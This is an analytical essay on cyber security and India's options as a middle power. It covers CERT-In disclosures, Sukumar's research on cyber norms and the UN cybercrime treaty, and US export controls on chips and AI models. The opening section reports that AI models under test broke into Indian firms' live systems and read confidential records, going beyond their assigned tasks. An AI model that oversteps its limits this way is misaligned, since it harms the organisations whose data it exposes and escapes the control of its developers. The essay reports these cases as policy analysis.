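Events in India soon tested these warnings. On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, the government's cyber security agency, disclosed that AI models under test had broken into Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). The models' developers had reported this voluntarily. CERT-In did not name the developers or the victims, and none of the victims had noticed the intrusion. In separate cases, criminals had used free AI tools to break into systems for money. Attacks that once took days from first entry to final damage now took a few hours, and organisations that cleaned up badly suffered a second attack within days.

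The AI models under test and the criminals both exploited old, well-known gaps, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). These included disused and test APIs that organisations had left open to the internet, Deshmukh (2026) reports in *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚*, a Japanese translation of an article in The Hindu. This is good evidence for Sukumar's warning about abandoned APIs. DSCI, an Indian industry body, had similarly forecast in its *Cyber Security Outlook 2025* that the abuse of APIs would outpace attacks on websites.

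In November CERT-In warned of a campaign against financial firms in which attackers used AI tools to automate break-ins "at machine speed", according to CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026). The targets included digital lenders, cryptocurrency exchanges and payment service providers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). Researchers linked at least two of the four tools to China, but anyone could find the tools online, and CERT-In did not say that a state had coordinated the attacks, according to InternetUA's *Хакери атакували індійські фінансові установи за допомогою китайського ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. The attackers struck at weekends and on holidays, when fewer people were watching.

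The thieves sent the money to accounts at several banks, then quickly moved or withdrew it through IMPS and NEFT, two of India's shared payment systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026). They got in through the firms' own systems and used the shared infrastructure to move the money out. Sukumar had focused on attacks on public databases. The campaign points to another risk of openness, which is that thieves can also use shared systems to move money quickly.

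More importantly, Sukumar's forecast chiefly concerned hostile states attacking AI services, whereas in the Indian cases AI carried out the attacks, either for criminals or by going beyond its assigned tasks. None of the reports describes corrupted training data or a disabled health service. CERT-In named no victims, so it is unclear whether any of them ran public systems.

The dilemma looks more urgent than it did in 2022 because an attacker now needs less skill. CERT-In said in April 2026 that the most advanced AI was "lowering the barrier to orchestrating complex cyber attacks", according to CyberPeace's *India Raises the Alarm*. If criminals can do much of what once took a state's resources, a middle power has to worry about its middleware even when it is at peace with its neighbours. The law firm JSA (2026), summarising CERT-In's guidance, notes that the possible damage is also growing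 as organisations depend more on cloud services and AI platforms.

Sukumar (2022), in *'Responsibility to detect?'*, described defensive AI software that collects security data from every part of a network, uses machine learning to pick out unusual behaviour, and alerts the people in charge or sometimes responds by itself. International law forbids a state to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state, but a government can often say that it did not know. Sukumar argued that better detection would weaken that excuse and so raise the standard of care that states owe one another. He acknowledged that not all states accept such a duty in cyberspace.

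CERT-In uses AI to detect incidents in real time, according to The Free Press Journal's *CERT-In Strengthens India's Cybersecurity Landscape Through Research, Partnerships, & AI Innovation*. But in the October cases, India learned of the intrusions only because the AI companies reported them. Any detection software the victims had did not work, and governments can still plausibly claim they did not know. More recent proposals put more weight on human control than Sukumar did. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) call for explicit thresholds at which a person must step in.

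### Partners, norms and strategic autonomy

Sukumar expects the dilemma to make middle powers more active in cyber diplomacy in two ways. The first is collective defence. Middle powers lack the money for strong cyber forces and have "over-invested" in policies and agencies, which are easy to see but deter few attackers. Even states that usually avoid alliances may therefore seek help from countries with better capabilities, including great powers. His example is the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan). Concern about China's military assertiveness was the group's main motive, and its cybersecurity partnership commits members to share information about threats, develop software standards and improve their ability to handle attacks on critical infrastructure.

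He does not discuss how this would affect India's strategic autonomy. An agreement to exchange warnings and standards would reduce it little, since India could still refuse to join in any response and could work with other partners. Closer help would reduce it more. To find an intruder in a health network, a foreign agency may need to see inside it, and India would rely for its defence on the country whose companies already supply many of the cloud tools. India is unlikely to accept that. The Carnegie Endowment paper on India's cyber doctrine notes that agencies within the Prime Minister's Office have a strong role in the most sensitive operations, and describes limits to Western influence over Indian cyber strategy. If India accepts the warnings but refuses access to its networks, it will keep its autonomy but get less protection.

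The October intrusions show that India also depends on AI companies, which Sukumar did not anticipate. No Quad partner is known to have warned India, which could learn of the intrusions only from companies that chose to disclose them. *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026) calls the response an early test of whether New Delhi and Washington can manage the risks of advanced AI together.

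The other course is to negotiate norms on the security of AI services. Sukumar suggests that middle powers could build on Singapore's guidelines or the work of the European Union's cyber security agency, in intergovernmental forums or ones that include companies, and could encourage industry to write guidelines for secure APIs. This fits strategic autonomy better, because India can support a rule without choosing a side. Norms will not restrain criminals, but they might have more effect on AI companies, which could agree to keep their tests away from live systems and to tell the victims promptly when they fail to do so.

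Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) asks whether middle powers have any agency. In June 2026 only a few governments and companies, most of them American, could use the models best at finding security flaws. Other countries could align with the United States or China in the hope of protection, or coordinate among themselves. Chatham House sees merit in alignment, since the next big advance is unlikely to come from anywhere else, but notes that it does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Chatham House has also warned elsewhere that junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if the larger power's priorities change. The paper concludes that only coordination gives middle powers agency.

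In practice this would mean strengthening an existing network of countries that share information on AI risks, so it could also support cross-border rapid response teams. Middle powers could negotiate as a bloc with AI companies, which want their customers' trust and have their own reasons to avoid a widespread breakdown. Switzerland, Singapore or the United Kingdom could host emergency channels between governments. The Quad does not fit neatly into either of Chatham House's two paths, because it is a form of coordination that includes one of the two AI superpowers.

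Middle powers probably have some bargaining power with AI companies, but it is modest. Anthropic offered the European Union access to its model after talks, and OpenAI granted access to the European Commission, but few middle powers have a market that size. India's population is large enough to make companies listen, and it could bargain alongside other middle powers without leaving the Quad. It can also fix many of the faults on CERT-In's list on its own by shutting down old APIs and storing its keys properly. It needs partners mainly for what it cannot produce at home, above all early access to the models that are first to find such faults.

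## Great-power rules, export controls and India's options, 2024 to 2026

A government or company that gives India early access to an AI model can also withdraw that access, and few international rules would prevent this. In much of his recent work, Sukumar examines why rules for digital technology are so hard to agree on. He published three articles in 2024, two with Dennis Broeders of Leiden University and one with Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral candidate there. The articles are about internet security rather than AI or chips, but they also concern how much freedom the great powers leave other states to act.

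### Why cyber cooperation stays informal

States have discussed cyberattacks at the UN since 1998 without agreeing on a treaty to limit them. Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024), in *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, attribute this to geopolitics and the influence of companies and other private bodies. They call an institution informal if it has no founding treaty or charter and no permanent secretariat. Such a body can issue only non-binding guidelines.

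In the early years the United States thought it was ahead in cyber operations and did not want a treaty to restrict it. Russia and China wanted a treaty largely for that reason. They also wanted control over online content, which Western governments saw as an attack on free speech. As power spread among more states, neither camp could impose its terms. Both had reasons to keep talking, so they settled for voluntary texts.

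Companies reinforce governments' preference for informal rules over treaties. A few cloud providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, set security policies that serve as standards for all their users, and governments find it easier to build on these than to write obligations that conflict with them. Governments also listen to companies more in informal talks than in treaty negotiations. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is non-binding, restricted exports of "intrusion software". Companies and researchers objected that the wording would cover ordinary security testing, and in 2017 the members added exemptions.

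In 1998 Russia asked the UN for a treaty to regulate "information weapons". Western governments would not discuss one, and after years of bargaining the General Assembly agreed only to a group that would "examine relevant international concepts". Six such groups of government experts met between 2004 and 2021. Their main achievement was a set of eleven voluntary norms, including one that states should not let others use their territory for cyberattacks. The fifth group failed to agree on a report in 2017, and the General Assembly responded by setting up two bodies with almost the same task.

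Sukumar and colleagues argue that Russia put up with this because it values any institution that dilutes American leadership. The norms also borrow the language of international law, so a state can treat them as nearly binding when that suits it. The case fits their point about geopolitics better than their point about companies. Private firms began to participate seriously in these talks only around 2011, long after Russia's treaty had stalled, so they may explain why informality lasted but not how it began.

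Sukumar and his colleagues call India a "swing state", along with Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. These countries can pick a side in each negotiation and play the powers off against each other. Voluntary texts make this easy, since a state can endorse two rival ones and take on few obligations under either. Sukumar and his co-authors warn that a country this inconsistent can still lose its credibility and, in the long run, its ability to form alliances.

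### India's selective engagement

Basu (2024), in *Ideological Agnosticism and Selective Engagement*, describes how India uses this freedom. India has voted for contradictory resolutions from Russia and the United States. It accepts that existing international law applies to cyberspace but, unlike several other states, has not explained in detail how it applies. Indian politicians often talk about "data sovereignty" at home, but at the UN Indian diplomats affirm only what other states have already agreed on sovereignty. India is much more forthcoming on practical matters such as secure supply chains, critical infrastructure and a portal through which governments would share information and training.

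Basu argues that voluntary norms will not restrain India's adversaries, so Delhi prefers agreements with individual partners and small groups such as the Quad. Several parts of the government have a say in cyber diplomacy, but none has put much effort into forming a common position, and companies and civic groups are busy with domestic laws. India behaves differently at the World Trade Organization, where outcomes are binding and all interested parties lobby hard.

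The benefit is that India can decide case by case, as it did over Chinese suppliers in its 5G trials. But Basu says it gives up a chance to shape the rules of the internet, which fits poorly with its ambition to lead. He also advises potential partners to stop looking for an Indian doctrine and to offer help with specific problems.

### The cybercrime treaty

If India keeps quiet mainly because UN norms are voluntary, it should have been louder in the UN's cybercrime negotiations, which aimed from the start at a binding treaty. Sukumar and Basu (2024), in *Back to the territorial state*, studied these talks to find out what China and Russia want in place of the "liberal cyber order". In the paper, that term means open data flows, respect for civil liberties online, and rules that private bodies help to write.

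Sukumar and Basu compared six documents: Russia's draft treaty, China's suggestions, two joint proposals by Russia, China and several developing countries, and two versions of the chair's draft on which governments had marked their changes. The marked drafts are the most useful because they show which state wanted which words. Sukumar and Basu also watched recordings of speeches. Their evidence runs from February 2022 to September 2023.

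Sukumar and Basu found that many proposals had little to do with ordinary cybercrime. Russia wanted to criminalise software that could interfere with critical information infrastructure or copy information from it, which would have covered Western intelligence operations. China proposed that states should not bypass security measures to collect data from companies or individuals abroad. Other proposals would have given governments more power over companies and campaigners. Both countries wanted to criminalise providing any digital service with the intent that someone use it for an offence, and Sukumar and Basu think this could have covered secure messaging apps and tools for evading censorship.

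Russia was the more stubborn of the two, as the record of the September 2023 session shows:

| Issue | Russia | China | States that backed the proposals | Some opponents outside Europe and the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on critical information infrastructure | Put its clause back after the chair removed it | Let its own clause go | Iran, Belarus, Burkina Faso, Venezuela, Egypt | Chile, Mexico, Japan |
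| Human rights safeguards | Tried to delete the whole provision | Sought only to limit safeguards on data transfers | Vietnam, Venezuela, Burkina Faso | Brazil, Senegal, Uganda |
| Refusing to help prosecute political offences | Tried to delete the right to refuse | Did not support Russia | Tanzania, Morocco, Egypt | Brazil, Kenya, Philippines |
| Jurisdiction over acts abroad | Claimed it wherever an act had effects at home | Wanted a "true and sufficient" link | Syria, Belarus, Nicaragua | South Africa, Chile, Colombia |

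Sukumar and Basu suggest that China held back because it has more to lose from a disrupted digital economy. They add that US agencies suspected China's military of breaking into American infrastructure, which the proposed clause would have made a crime. This explanation is conjecture, though it fits the pattern. Their account of what the proposals would do is firmer than their account of motives, which they infer from the wording and official speeches. They could not follow the last year of bargaining in the same way because later drafts do not show who wanted what and the closed meetings left no public record.

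At a seminar in Delhi in March 2025, a participant asked Sukumar and Basu whether proposals with so few backers threaten anything, according to *The UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025), a summary by the host, the Centre for Social and Economic Progress (CSEP). Others in the room replied that support was spread over many proposals. The question is still fair, because even the infrastructure clause had only five declared backers besides Russia. The more worrying point in the article is that many emerging powers said nothing for or against the proposals.

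India does not appear among the supporters or opponents of any of the proposals that Sukumar and Basu tabulate, while Brazil and South Africa, also swing states, opposed some of them. The fact that most UN norms are voluntary therefore cannot fully explain India's reticence. The CSEP summary gives two other reasons, an expansive Indian view of state sovereignty and a wish to stay close to Western partners. One participant thought India's real position was closer to Russia's than to America's. The discussion also covered a failed Indian proposal to give states ownership and control of their citizens' data stored abroad, which suggests that India will promote its own proposals even when it avoids taking a position on Russia's.

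The UN adopted the convention in December 2024. India took an active part in the talks but did not sign, according to Vajiram & Ravi, a coaching company for India's civil service examinations. The company calls this a cost-benefit calculation. By staying out, India avoids the treaty's duties but will probably have less influence over how members apply them.

### Protecting the internet's core

States that cannot agree on cyberattacks in general might still agree not to attack the parts of the internet that everyone uses. In *Core concerns*, Broeders and Sukumar (2024) want a legal and diplomatic framework to protect this "public core", which consists of the systems that route data, translate names into numerical addresses, allocate those addresses and encrypt traffic. It includes physical infrastructure, such as undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet, as well as technical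 protocols and the organisations that maintain them.

Internet routing relies heavily on trust between networks. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom changed its routing instructions to block YouTube inside the country. Networks elsewhere adopted the change automatically, and YouTube became unreachable for much of the internet.

Broeders and Sukumar see states as the main threat, and not only authoritarian ones. Russia has diverted traffic meant for occupied parts of Ukraine through its own networks. Ukraine asked the body that runs the naming system to revoke Russian domains such as ".ru", but it refused. After the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions, several internet exchange points disconnected large Russian providers. A framework built on restraint would therefore have to cover economic pressure as well as hacking.

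In 2017 an international commission called on governments and others not to "intentionally and substantially" damage the general availability or integrity of the internet's public core, wording that still allows a good deal of spying. The Paris Call included this norm, and 81 states had endorsed the Call by the time Broeders and Sukumar wrote. The two scholars want governments to spell out what the norm covers and how international law applies.

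The legal part is difficult because the law mostly turns on whether an attack seriously harmed a particular state within its territory or coerced it in matters that are its own to decide. An attack on a shared protocol may not clearly do either. International law might even permit a wronged state to cut an opponent off from internet exchange points, if the response is proportionate. The G7 and the EU exempted internet access from their sanctions on Russia, but that was a political choice, and a later government could choose differently.

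Governments can also use the phrase "public core" to claim more control, as Russia did in 2021 when it argued that states should run the internet's critical resources. Broeders and Sukumar tell their allies to "beware of Russians and Chinese bearing gifts". But Western governments guard their sovereignty too. When Singapore suggested calling this infrastructure "supranational", the United States, France, Estonia and Japan objected that it sits on national territory. An agreement that restrains everyone will need concessions from these governments as well.

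Broeders and Sukumar discuss in their edited collection, *Protecting the Internet's Core*, whether states must only refrain from attacks or also watch for and stop threats that reach beyond their borders. MIT Press is due to publish the book in January 2027.

### Supplies that others can stop

India would gain if the same restraint applied to chips, minerals and AI models, so that nobody used them to enforce political demands, though Sukumar has not proposed this. Such restraint is unlikely because particular countries and companies own these resources and profit from controlling them.

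He has written little on chips or supply chains. No title on his Leiden publication list, which ends in 2024, concerns either. The article on informality mentions in passing the arrangement among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to limit transfers of semiconductor technology to China, and *Core concerns* notes that some countries do not want to depend on Chinese cables. He does not seem to have published anything on AI since the middleware chapter, or to have commented on the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026. This section therefore applies his ideas to events he does not seem to have written about.

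In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued AI diffusion rules that sorted the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips and models. China was in the most restricted tier. India was in the middle tier, where it faced ad hoc obstacles and paperwork, according to *Heads you win, tails I lose* in India's World. The Trump administration rescinded the rules within months. It also banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for that market, but later reversed the ban. It may have done so because China had restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025, China extended those restrictions, affecting the whole world, including India. Trump threatened new tariffs and controls on software, then made a deal with Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea.

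India's World argues that India loses whether the United States and China fight or make up. When they fight, they restrict supplies to everyone, but a reconciliation gives Washington less reason to court China's neighbours and companies less reason to move factories from China to India. Trump had already threatened Apple with tariffs for making iPhones in India. The argument about reconciliation seems overstated, since a truce that loosens controls on chips and rare earths would also help Indian buyers.

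On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. This dependence is more immediate than the kind the diffusion rules created, because a company keeps the chips it has already bought but loses a rented model as soon as the provider withdraws it. An Indian health service that ran on such a model could be without it for weeks because of a decision in Washington.

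### Alignment with democracies

The best argument for siding with the United States and its allies is that it brings better treatment. South Korea was in the top tier of the diffusion rules. Tran (2026) recounts in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that it had also won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China. India, which belongs to the Quad but has no alliance with the United States, was a tier below. Even India's World, which opposes full alignment with either power, concedes that aligning with the United States might remove the obstacles to technology and capital.

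But in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the Korean waivers. South Korea is an ally that hosts American troops and has an industry the world needs. If it could not be sure of its access, India could hardly expect more. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is a further warning, because in that case the government acted against a leading American company. Alignment gives a country higher priority but no control over the supply, and for India it would also strain ties with Russia and end much of its strategic autonomy.

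Sukumar's writing supports aligning with the West on rules. He and Broeders defend restraint and shared governance of the internet against Russian and Chinese versions of sovereignty, and he urged Delhi to take a similar position in 2015. None of the three articles recommends an alliance or suggests that voting with the West on internet governance would get India better access to chips.

### Hedging and brokerage

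Tran thinks some middle powers can benefit from the rivalry. Nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, so the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about their systems by looking inside them. Tran argues that trust has to come from testing, certification and audits, and that a technically capable state with ties to both sides could provide these or help the two sides agree on them.

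Tran's cases do this in different ways. South Korea delays its commitments, while Singapore offers rules and audits that work with several systems. India tries to change what the discussion is about. At the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, it moved attention from the dangers of AI towards development and inclusion. Tran expected the 2026 summit to build on this, and it did. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits, and India's wish to be a counterweight to the United States and China. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ask what having a Global South host means for future talks.

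Setting an agenda falls well short of brokering a deal. Tran does not show that either power changed its export policy or accepted an Indian audit because of India's efforts, and acknowledges that the paper offers no complete causal theory. South Korea can wait because it makes more than 60 per cent of the world's memory chips, according to a projection Tran cites. India has engineers, a huge market and experience with DPI, but nothing it could withhold to stop American or Chinese factories. A broker also needs two sides that cannot settle things themselves, and the United States and China reached a deal in Busan without India.

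Sukumar comes closest to this course in his writing on swing states, though he and his co-authors describe those states' behaviour more than they recommend it. He had praised hedging in 2016, but by 2024 he was concerned with what inconsistency does to a country's reputation. Reputation matters even more for a would-be auditor than for an ordinary negotiator. If India wants others to trust its judgement on AI, it can't stay silent whenever that judgement might annoy someone.

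### Building capacity at home

A country that can make or run the technology it needs has less to fear from the United States and China. The best precedent is India's nuclear and space programmes, which survived decades of export controls partly because India had learned the basics from Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union and France before the controls tightened. India's World concludes from this that India should work with foreign partners while they are still willing. It also proposes that India and Europe develop open tools for designing chips and an open alternative to CUDA, the Nvidia software on which much AI work depends. Open technology is harder to restrict, because once an Indian company has its own copy of an open model, no foreign government can recall it the way Washington recalled Anthropic's.

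This is fairly open techno-nationalism, and it would be slow and expensive. Nuclear and space programmes had a few state customers who would wait and pay, whereas an Indian chip would have to compete with better ones that businesses can usually still buy. Open software would not supply rare earths or a chip factory either. India's World therefore puts as much weight on diffusion, which means spreading the use of AI across the economy. It relies on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that Britain and later the United States rose because they spread new general-purpose technologies more widely than their rivals.

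The cases of the solar cooker and NICNET in Sukumar's *Midnight's Machines* support this last idea more than they support making hardware domestically. The book is a good warning against prestige projects, but it does not specify which parts of the AI supply chain India should try to own or how much it should pay for them.
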